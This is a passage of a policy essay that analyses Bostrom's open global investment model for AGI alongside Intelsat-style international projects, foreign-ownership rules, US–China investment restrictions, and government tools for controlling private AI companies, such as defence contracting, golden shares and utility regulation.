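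An American victory could threaten a rival's security in several ways. Bostrom expects AGI to help with military planning, drones, weapons research and cyberattacks. Even without military uses, it could make one country's economy grow so fast that other countries could no longer match its armed forces. A rival could spend its dividends on defence, but it could not buy systems that the United States refused to export. The basic OGI model also lets the United States keep restricting rivals' access to advanced chips. China could thus invest in the American project while the United States tried to slow China's own.

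Bostrom suggests adding arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts if other countries need stronger assurances. If an agreement raised a country's expected security after an American victory from 50% to 90% of what its own victory would bring, it would add 0.2 to *v*, twice as much as the largest stake would. But an American state project could offer the same agreement, so this is not an advantage of OGI.

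Foreign shareholding might be more useful for deterring sabotage. If Chinese investors owned 20% of a $1.4 trillion company, a cyberattack that reduced its value by a tenth would cost them $28 billion. They could sell beforehand, but selling $280 billion of stock would push down the price and might alert the company. Still, a government that feared permanent military inferiority would probably accept that loss.

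The people who decided on the attack might also not be the investors who lost money. Bostrom hopes that members of a rival's political and economic elite will own shares personally and favour restraint. But these shareholders would be easy to accuse of putting their own money before their country, especially during a confrontation, when their influence would matter most.

### American limits on foreign owners

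The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can approve an investment with conditions or stop a foreign buyer from taking control of an American company, and Bostrom notes that it can sometimes block even a large minority stake. In defence companies, measures against foreign ownership, control or influence may cap the foreign stake or restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information. The more the military relied on AGI Corp, the stronger the case for such limits would be. Bostrom recognises that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, might need special waivers.

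The White House's *America First Investment Policy*, a presidential memorandum of 21 February 2025, directs officials to use CFIUS to restrict investment in American technology by anyone affiliated with China. It also promises a faster process for investors from allied countries if they avoid partnerships with foreign adversaries. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund might therefore have to choose between close ties to China and easy access to American AI companies. Since May 2025, CFIUS has been testing a programme that collects information from frequent foreign investors in advance, but its legal powers over their investments have not changed.

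The memorandum still welcomes passive investments from "all foreign persons", meaning stakes without control, votes, board seats or access to private technical information. Passive shares would be enough for the financial part of Bostrom's argument, because they can pay the same dividends as voting shares. But passive shares would give a rival no influence over which military systems the company built or who could buy them.

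Anthropic's IPO was less open than this policy might suggest. According to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, a Spanish-language article based on Bloomberg reporting, several banks refused orders from institutional investors in mainland China and Hong Kong or told them they were unlikely to receive shares. Unnamed people familiar with the offering attributed this partly to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on trade in defence products. Anthropic's prospectus did not state any such restriction.

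Some investors looked for indirect ways to invest. Nayar's *Anthropic IPO Reportedly Closed To China, Hong Kong Buyers, Mirroring SpaceX Playbook* describes an order from a Chinese technology founder's family office through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. Others considered special investment vehicles or swaps, contracts that pay according to a share's price without making the investor its owner. It was unclear whether these attempts would succeed. A hidden stake might make its owner less eager to race, but the United States could not rely on that effect if it did not know about the stake.

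The exclusion may have applied only to the IPO. Banks also turned away mainland Chinese and Hong Kong buyers from SpaceX's $86.2 billion IPO, but Gestión reports that they could buy the shares once trading began. If the same was true of Anthropic, Chinese investors mainly missed the chance to buy at the offering price. Purchases in the IPO would have been far too small to affect a national decision about racing. If Chinese investors had bought a tenth of the shares in the basic offering, they would own about 0.6% of the company, worth about $8 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That would add about 0.003 to *v* in the example where profits make up half the value.

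Chinese shareholders could own part of Anthropic without being allowed to use its products. In September 2025 the company extended its ban on customers in China to businesses anywhere that were more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported countries, according to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*. An executive estimated the effect on revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Apart from dividends, access to the products would be one of the main benefits to China of an American victory, and the ban removes it.

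### Investment between the United States and China

The United States also limits what Americans can own in China. Since 2 January 2025 it has prohibited certain investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and required investors to report others, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the COINS Act, which writes the programme into statute and widens it. According to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act takes effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027.

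In October 2026 the Treasury published a draft rule that would ban more AI investments, including some that investors now only have to report (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). It would also extend the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The public can comment until 7 December.

The existing rules exempt some publicly traded securities, an exception that McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) discusses. This matters for OGI because it leaves Americans a way to own part of a Chinese developer that lists its shares. The exception may not last, since the 2025 memorandum said the administration would consider restricting investment in listed Chinese companies too, including by pension funds and university endowments.

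China has imposed its own limits. In April 2026 its regulators told several technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American investment unless the government approved it, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. The regulators also did not want ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to let existing shareholders sell their shares to Americans without approval.

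Rules that took effect on 1 June let the Chinese government review overseas investments for their effect on national security. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) cites an analyst who thinks the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors, to keep sensitive technology under Beijing's control. Buying Anthropic shares on an exchange would not transfer any technology to the United States, so the rules may not prevent it. But a large Chinese stake in AGI Corp would probably need approval from both governments, and each has been making cross-border investment in AI harder.

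These restrictions make it hard to reduce enmity on both sides, which the racing model requires. They also suggest that the two governments care more about keeping technology and influence from each other than about sharing profits. Bostrom could answer that OGI is a proposal to change such policies, but the governments would have to relax their restrictions before shared ownership could begin to reduce the rivalry that led to them.

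### A company hosted in China

Bostrom says any technologically capable country could host an OGI company. A LessWrong commenter called this misleading, because part of the model's appeal is that property rights, investor protection and corporate governance are well established. The commenter argued that in China, the most likely host after the United States, property rights are weaker and more arbitrary, boards are less independent, and the state and the Communist Party interfere more.

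Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of OGI only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable assurances that their rights would be respected. He thought such a company might still be better than a Chinese company without those assurances or a Chinese state project. In his view, the commenter's points make a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. His answer is consistent, but it makes the assurances part of the definition, and the main practical difficulty is how China could convince foreign investors that it would protect their rights.

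Some Chinese companies trade in the United States through variable interest entities. Foreigners buy shares in an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business but does not own it. The White House memorandum ordered a review of these arrangements because they limit the ownership rights and protections of American investors. If AGI made such a business enormously valuable, its foreign shareholders would depend on Beijing to let those contracts stand.

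What happened to Manus, a developer of AI agents, is a recent warning to foreign shareholders. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, and the American company Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement without detailed reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta’s AI startup deal* (2026). Manus's website already described it as part of Meta, which said the deal fully complied with the law. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again. China might treat small foreign shareholders more gently than a buyer of the whole company. But it reversed a completed sale of a company that had left the country, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to months of public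 litigation and a partial victory for Anthropic.

Foreign shareholders might also be unable to use a Chinese company's best systems. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026), China proposed in October 2026 to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, possibly including models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The proposal would ban some exports entirely, such as large models trained on sensitive national data. Other countries would then have the same worry about a Chinese AGI company that China has about an American one.

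If a Chinese company led the race and offered Americans a fifth of its shares, the United States would almost certainly keep developing AGI, even if it trusted China to pay the dividends. There is little reason to expect China to respond differently to an American offer. Bostrom accepts that China might be more willing to close its own projects for one that governments owned jointly, like Intelsat, than for an American company, even one it could invest in on equal terms. He considers either outcome unlikely at present.

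## Intelsat, and the plans to copy it for AI

Governments set up Intelsat, but an American company called Comsat, not the US government, held the US stake. The public could buy shares in Comsat. Comsat has more in common with Bostrom's AGI Corp than Intelsat does.

### A private company with a public task

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it planned a global satellite system. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's study of Intelsat for Forethought, the government objected because AT&T's design did not suit the government's aims. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Such a system suited the busy routes between America and Europe, but the government wanted to reach poorer countries and win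 them over from communism, and the military wanted ground stations simple enough to move. Geosynchronous satellites, which orbit at the same rate as the Earth turns, suited both aims better.

Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought passing a new law would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. The US Congress settled the matter in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* by authorising a profit-making company that would not be a government agency. The company, Comsat, dates from 1 February 1963, according to its fifteenth-anniversary history (COMSAT, 1978).

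The Act reserved half of Comsat's shares for telephone and telegraph companies. Other investors could own the rest, but none could own more than 10% of the voting shares. Each group elected six of the fifteen directors, and the US president appointed the other three with the Senate's consent. No telephone company could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not take over the board. The first shares could cost no more than $100 each, and Comsat had to sell them in a way that encouraged wide ownership among Americans. Foreigners could own up to a fifth of the other investors' half, or about a tenth of the company. Bostrom also suggests a 20% limit, but for each country separately.

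The federal regulator approved the satellites' technical design and decided whether Comsat could borrow money or issue more shares. Comsat also had to tell the State Department about its business negotiations abroad. If the company acted against the purposes in the Act, the attorney general could take it to court.

Congress reserved the right to change or repeal the Act at any time, which is almost the opposite of the promise Bostrom wants a host government to give. Comsat's IPO in June 1964 still raised $200 million, about $2 billion today, and demand for the shares exceeded supply. This is only weak evidence that AGI Corp could do without the promise, because the Act kept most foreign investors out and a satellite company was a much less tempting target for seizure.

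### Votes and returns under the interim agreement

Comsat had already ordered its first satellite when other countries joined the project in August 1964. An annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists each founding member's quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based these quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic.

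| Member | Quota |
|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

The American quota started at 61%, though MacAskill and Hadshar give it as 60.1%, perhaps by transposing two digits. New members could together take up to 17% of the total, which would reduce every existing member's quota in proportion. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%, so Comsat could always win an ordinary vote alone.

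On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. Under the original quotas, Comsat, the largest member, needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European votes. The European members could block a decision on their own only if at least seven of them refused to support it.

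For some of these subjects, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points. The United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, and with their support it could overrule all fifteen European members on these subjects once the sixty days had passed. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

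The members expected the system to cost $200 million, of which Comsat's share was $122 million, well below what it had raised from its shareholders. Investors could therefore pay for the American stake, though the government had already funded much of the early research and owned the rockets. The other members also shared the costs Comsat had run up before they joined.

Intelsat set its charges high enough to cover operating costs, repay the members' capital and give them a return on it. Suppose it collected $50 million in a year, spent $20 million on operations and credited the remaining $30 million to members. Britain would receive 8.4% of that $30 million, or about $2.5 million. If Britain also accounted for 8.4% of the system's use, it would have paid $4.2 million in charges. Its net cost would be about $1.7 million, its share of the operating costs.

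A member whose use matched its investment was therefore mostly getting its own money back. This made Intelsat more like a cooperative than an ordinary company. Members wanted cheap communications, and owning the system was a way to get them. An AGI project that followed the same rule would give the largest stakes to the heaviest users of AI, and very small ones to countries too poor to use much of it.

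### The permanent agreement and the end of the monopoly

The interim agreement set targets of basic global coverage by late 1967 and a permanent agreement by January 1970. The satellites reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreement took effect only in February 1973, after four years of negotiation and ratification.

Under the new rules in that agreement (Intelsat, 1971), investment shares would follow actual use, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, which had roughly twenty seats. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. The United States therefore lost its guaranteed veto. With 40% of the votes, it could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but the other governors could still outvote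 it by the second route unless at least three of them took its side. Comsat lost its position as manager in 1979, when its six-year contract ran out.

The United States had expected these losses and accepted them in 1964 in return for control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite, while its technological lead was greatest. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow over time. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States would then have less reason to make the same bargain, and it would also have less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

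The permanent agreement required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international system, but Intelsat could respond only with recommendations. American control over rockets had probably protected Intelsat more. Western Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, and from 1965 a presidential directive prohibited launching rival communications satellites from the United States. Regional systems spread in the 1980s, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete in 1984. Advanced chips might protect an AGI project in the same way, for as long as its members controlled the supply.

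The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up Intersputnik with its allies in 1971. Intersputnik's founding agreement bases cooperation on respect for "the sovereignty and independence of states". Intersputnik remained small, partly because most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic. This small rival did Intelsat little harm, but a rival AGI project could be dangerous even with few members and customers.

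By the 1990s, competition from other satellites and undersea cables had forced prices down, and with the Cold War over, Washington had less political reason to support a global system. On 17 March 2000, Congress passed a law to privatise the system, according to the US Code (2004), and the special rules for Comsat's board lapsed the same day. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. It listed its shares in New York in 2013, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 with about $15 billion of debt, and now belongs to the satellite operator SES. Much of that debt came from buyouts after privatisation, so the bankruptcy is not evidence against joint ownership by governments.

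### What the precedent supports

MacAskill and Hadshar find Intelsat's origins encouraging. The United States had the technology and money to build a system alone, and no ally had seriously pressed it to share. It chose an international system because imposing a satellite network on other countries would have been poor propaganda. The negotiations succeeded within two years of the 1962 Act, partly because there were few parties, with the Europeans bargaining as a bloc, and partly because the interim agreement left the hardest questions for later.

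They also think a joint project can influence what kind of technology people build. Without government intervention, AT&T would probably have built medium-altitude satellites for rich countries. An AGI project could similarly fund safe and useful applications and forbid dangerous ones. This is a good argument for public direction, but public direction doesn't require joint ownership. The United States changed AT&T's plans by creating Comsat, before it had a serious plan to involve other countries.

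The study lists four differences between AGI and satellites. First, AGI's benefits could be vastly larger, which might help negotiations because even a small share would be worth having. Second, its military uses would matter more, so the United States would be less willing to share the technology. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes because of American export rules. Third, governments have been less involved in developing AI than they were with satellites, so they have less expertise. Fourth, the United States depends on allies for AI, above all on the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are needed to make advanced chips. This gives the allies a stronger position than they had in 1964, but could slow the negotiations.

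The difference in private investment has become the most serious obstacle to copying Intelsat for AI. The government stepped in before AT&T had a working global system, and new members could join Comsat's project at cost. By late 2026, investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each, far more than either had spent. Their shareholders would lose heavily if governments bought in at cost, but if governments paid the market price, they would be paying for profits the companies have not yet earned.

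### The design of January 2026

The 2025 study left open who should belong to an "Intelsat for AGI", how they should vote and how they could enforce the agreement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by MacAskill, proposes answers and includes a draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong and wants to give critics a specific proposal to respond to.

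Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because of their place in the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members.

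| Holder | Part of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries could be in good standing without joining if they refrained from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. In return they would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would divide 10% of its profits among countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population. If it made $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $260 million plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. Countries not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI.

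Members would need permission to use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful calculations per second, they would reach that limit in about 116 days. A developer with permission would still have to accept oversight to show that its model could not do much to automate AI research.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the resulting models. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain enough of a lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. But speeding up AGI would be a mistake if the lead turned out to be short, because rivals could learn from the project's progress and everyone would have less time to prepare.

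He hopes that both inducements and threats would persuade the United States to take part. Allies could share the costs, supply researchers and guarantee a supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or set up a competing project, and in an extreme case some countries might threaten to attack data centres. MacAskill says many of these demands are far from likely today. They would become more plausible if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but he thinks those leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction of joining would be sharing costs, which matters less while private investors are willing to pay.

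### Who could block a decision

With 52% of the equity, the United States could win any vote that needed only a simple majority. Major decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on its goals and amending the treaty. According to the design's summary, these would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty, however, requires only two-thirds of the votes.

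The difference matters because companies and individuals would have no votes, and the equity set aside for countries in good standing might have none either. The draft does not specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total. If it doesn't count, the American share of the votes depends on who buys the 23% for sale.

| Who can vote | US part of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
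|---|---|---|
| Founding members only | 77.6% | None |
| Founders, and countries that bought half the equity on sale | 66.2% | 0.3 points |
| Founders, and countries that bought all of it | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All of these, and countries in good standing | 52.0% | 14.7 points |

Under the draft treaty, if companies bought all the equity on sale, the United States could deploy a powerful model that its allies thought unsafe, even if the other eight founding members all voted against it. It could also amend the treaty alone. Every share that a company bought instead of a country would increase American control, so Washington would have a reason to encourage American companies to buy.

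The summary's second condition would prevent this. If the four chip-supplying founders opposed deployment and the Five Eyes countries supported it, only five of the nine founders would be in favour and the proposal would fail. Any four founders could block a major decision. Non-founding countries could not block one without a founder's support, even in the last row of the table, because the founders together would have 67% of the votes, just above two-thirds. Even if China bought all the equity on sale, it could not stop anything the founding members agreed on.

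The protection also covers releasing models better than it covers creating them. The list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run, or changing the limit on training outside the project. The United States could apparently decide both alone, unless restricted by the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds majority. A veto over deployment may come too late if the greatest danger arises while a model is still in the laboratory.

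### Keeping the technology secure

One reader of the 2025 study objected that it might be hard or impossible to stop technology from spreading out of a project with many countries, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. The proposers replied that some spread might be good because it would make it harder for one country to dominate. They would limit membership, require strict security from contractors and member governments, and share less information than Intelsat did. They also argued that countries inside the project would have less reason to build and publish their own models.

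Intelsat offers a partial precedent for selective sharing. Its members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but the rule excluded inventions related to rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. An AGI project could share profits and access to its models while withholding the weights. Deciding what to share would be harder, however, because the same weights can help both a hospital and a military planner.

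MacAskill would encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required at least six of the nine founding members. Forethought's version with footnotes suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, a method for splitting a secret number such as an encryption key. If two people are required, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require six people, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine.

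Splitting the key greatly reduces the risk of theft from storage. Suppose each of the nine founding members has an independent 5% chance per year of losing its part to spies. The chance that six or more lose theirs in the same year is about one in a million. If each member held a complete copy instead, the chance of at least one theft would be about 37% (1 − 0.95^9).

But a data centre must decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls its equipment might then copy them. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, so splitting the key would not reliably stop the American government from taking the model once it was in use. Splitting the key also does not protect research methods, which people can remember. If researchers and officials from all nine countries knew the methods, the risk of a leak would be closer to 37% than to one in a million.

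To deal with an American takeover, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to off-switches for the project's data centres. If any one of them could act alone, a country as small as New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and he doubts that the United States would accept this. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founding member its own chips and let it destroy only those. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but the United States would still have half the computing capacity if the other members destroyed their chips.

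An international project would probably be less secure than an American state project, because more people and governments could leak its secrets. It might still be more secure than private companies if governments protected it as they do military programmes. MacAskill counts better security among the advantages of an international project over regulated private development.

### Compared with open global investment and CERN

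Private investors could share in the profits of an Intelsat for AGI, but they would have no votes. Comsat's public shareholders had more power, because they elected six directors of the company, which held 61% of Intelsat's votes. Under OGI, private shareholders would keep control of the company, subject to its share classes and to government rules. The choice between the two plans may depend on whether shareholders would resist a dangerous step, which would favor OGI, or press for faster profits, which would favor the Intelsat plan.

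OGI could start much sooner because the companies and their investors already exist. The Intelsat plan needs a treaty and money from several governments, and its backers would have to persuade or defeat the companies whose largest training runs it would prohibit. Intelsat took two years to negotiate even though only one country had much bargaining power, and two years is a long time at the pace of AI development in 2026.

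The plan would also need a lot of public money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If countries in good standing received their 10% of the equity free and everyone else paid in proportion to their share, the United States would owe about $580 billion, nearly five times what Anthropic raised from investors in November. The other eight founders together would owe about $170 billion. Under OGI, investors could cover the cost instead of governments.

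In return, the governments would collect most of the profits. If profits were $1 trillion a year, the United States would receive $520 billion. A 21% tax on a private company with the same profits would raise $210 billion, not counting any tax on dividends. Intelsat's members exempted it from national income tax, so the country that hosted it could not take an extra share. A similar exemption for AGI would help the members other than the host, whereas under OGI the company's profits could be taxed mainly by its home country.

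The international plan has a mixed claim to legitimacy. Elected governments would supervise it, and it would give something to countries too poor to buy shares. It sets aside a tenth of the equity. That is about twice what an American state project would have to give away to match open investment on Bostrom's measure of inequality, if governments passed the money on to their citizens. But the founding members have less than a tenth of the world's people and would control all the major decisions. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it only as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would accept.

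CERN gives its member states equal votes and requires them to contribute according to national income. This is fairer to small countries than Intelsat's system, but the United States would be unlikely to put AGI under a council where it had one vote among many. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results, which suits particle physics but would be reckless for the weights of a dangerous model. And CERN has no profits to share, so countries have no financial reason to join. A CERN for AI would be better for safety research, which governments might want to publish anyway, than for building a commercial product.

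Comsat shows that an investor-owned company and an international body can also work together. A company could develop AGI with private money under special regulation and later, like Comsat, hold its country's stake in a joint project. The shareholders in Bostrom's proposal would keep a claim on profits, and other governments would gain formal votes that they could not get by buying ordinary shares. The company's owners would have to give up some control and probably some profit, and the host government would have to let other governments vote on a technology it considered vital to its defence.

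MacAskill has become less sure that governments should take over development. In a footnote to Forethought's design, he says he now expects AI's improvement of its own software to have a smaller effect than he once did, and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Both changes strengthen the case for regulated private companies, because a monopoly project is most useful when AI advances too fast for rules and competition to keep it safe.

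## Close government control of private companies

How well private development would work depends heavily on the regulation. Bostrom leaves the details of regulation outside his paper because they are not unique to OGI, but they determine how useful the host government's veto is and how much profit remains for shareholders. American weapons makers and utilities show how closely a government can control companies it does not own. The government is the weapons makers' main customer, and utilities need a regulator's approval for their prices.

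### How the Pentagon controls its suppliers

Lockheed Martin gets roughly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government and needs official permission to sell weapons abroad, so it cannot easily sell its products to other buyers. The government can therefore dictate a design, inspect the company's costs and limit its profit. When a research contract repays a supplier's costs plus a fixed fee, the fee may not exceed 15% of the estimated cost.

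Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it earned little from government contracts. AGI Corp would be in a weaker position if the government barred it from selling its best models to anyone else, which Bostrom thinks a government might do for security reasons. The government would then be the only customer for those models and could largely set the price.

Security clearances let the government decide who does classified work. It investigates applicants, can withdraw their clearances later, and grants clearances almost exclusively to US citizens. Export controls also apply inside the United States. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an engineer needs a licence to show controlled technical data to a foreign colleague, even in the same office, because this counts as an export. If the government applied both systems to AGI Corp, spying would become harder,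 but the company would lose many of its foreign researchers.

The Defense Contract Management Agency, which has roughly 10,000 staff, places inspectors in contractors' factories. They compare products with the contract's specifications and can reject any that fall short, which usually delays payment. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would have no comparable specification, because nobody can yet list measurements that would prove a model will behave safely. They could still check simpler things, such as who has access to the model weights and whether the company runs the tests it has promised.

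The Defense Production Act of 1950 also applies to companies without a defence contract. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Bostrom notes that officials can also use the Act to make companies disclose what their technology can do. President Biden used it this way in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 calculations. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Act could help the government divert AGI Corp's computing capacity to military work, but using it to forbid a dangerous training run would stretch a law designed to increase supply.

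These powers mostly help the government get what it wants as a buyer, which may not be safety. For example, more power over Anthropic would have helped the Pentagon remove the restrictions on Claude.

### Golden shares

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, usually with no claim on profits. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s, partly to prevent foreign takeovers. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for about $15 billion. US Steel now needs consent from the president or his nominee to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment, or close certain plants before agreed dates. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold these powers.

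The share affected a company decision within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that the administration would use its golden share to prevent this. The company reversed its decision.

A golden share in AGI Corp could let the government veto the release of a model, the transfer of weights abroad or the start of a very large training run. Officials could then stop a dangerous step on the day they learned of it, without a new law or a judge's permission. The share would pay no dividends, so the government would not lose dividend income by withdrawing a profitable model, as it would with ordinary shares.

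But a president could use the same veto to save jobs in a swing state, as the Granite City case suggests, or to punish a company that had criticised him. Investors would want the charter to list the decisions the veto covers and require a safety reason each time it is used. Even then, some might not invest. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital.

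The government would also need something to offer in return. US Steel accepted the share because its sale needed the president's approval. AGI Corp might accept one in exchange for the antitrust waiver or the restrictions on competitors that Bostrom describes, so a deal would be easier to reach with one favoured company than with several independent ones.

### How companies influence their overseers

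Bostrom observes that defence contractors lobby heavily and hire former officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 recently departed Defense Department staff in 2019. Some bring useful expertise, but officials who hope to work for a contractor have a reason not to antagonise it. Mergers have also reduced the number of main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 in the early 1990s to five, so the Pentagon often cannot drop one without harming its own programmes.

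The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to win control of their regulators, which is now called regulatory capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost AGI Corp $1 billion and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total. The company could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat the rule, while few people would spend an afternoon defending a $10 benefit. OGI might make this imbalance worse, because shareholders all over the country would have a financial interest in the company's success.

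Companies can also write the first draft of their own rules. Anthropic has shared a federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside review. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one. That last restriction would benefit Anthropic, which has already been in conflict with several parts of the government.

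Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to get rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Anthropic's bill is less open to this charge than many, because it builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models who earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, so Anthropic's smaller rivals would avoid the costs. The limits on who may stop a model, and on what grounds, deserve more suspicion.

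### Regulating a company as a utility

An electricity company in much of the United States has a licensed monopoly, meaning that no competitor may serve homes in its territory. Running two sets of wires down every street would be wasteful. In return, the company must serve anyone in the territory who pays, and a state commission controls its prices. The commission first decides how much revenue the company may collect:

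allowed revenue = operating costs + permitted return × capital invested.

Operating costs include wages, fuel and the yearly wear on equipment. Suppose an AI developer had $40 billion of these costs, $100 billion of invested capital and a permitted return of 9%. It could collect

40 + 0.09 × 100 = $49 billion.

The regulator would then set prices to bring in that amount. If the company could have charged $80 billion as an unregulated monopoly, its customers would save $31 billion a year and its profit would fall from $40 billion to $9 billion. The savings would go to people according to how much AI they bought instead of how many shares they owned. As with competition, this should spread the gains more widely.

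Shareholders would do much worse. If investors require a 9% return, a steady annual profit of $9 billion makes the company worth about $100 billion, the sum they put in. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would require an annual profit of $126 billion. Applying the formula to a company already valued at $1.4 trillion would therefore cut its value by about 93%. American courts might allow this. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court held that regulated prices should let a company attract capital and compensate investors for risk, but it did not guarantee the company's previous market value. Under OGI, the government would have to announce price control before the public bought shares, or investors could reasonably regard it as expropriation.

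The permitted return would also have to be much higher than for an electricity company. If AI capital had a 10% chance each year of becoming worthless, perhaps because a competitor made a breakthrough, investors who wanted 9% on average would need about 21% in years when that did not happen (1.09 ÷ 0.9 − 1). Allowed revenue in the example would rise from $49 billion to $61 billion. The regulator would have to estimate that risk, and the company would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

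### The incentive to overbuild

Price control rewards investment in equipment, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). If the regulator permits a return *s*, investors would have accepted *r*, and the company has capital *K*, its excess profit is

(*s* − *r*) × *K*.

If a company has $100 billion of capital, a permitted return of 9% and a required return of 7%, its shareholders earn $2 billion a year more than they require. Adding another $50 billion of capital could raise this excess to $3 billion. Saving on wages or electricity would earn shareholders nothing, because the regulator would reduce the allowed revenue by the same amount.

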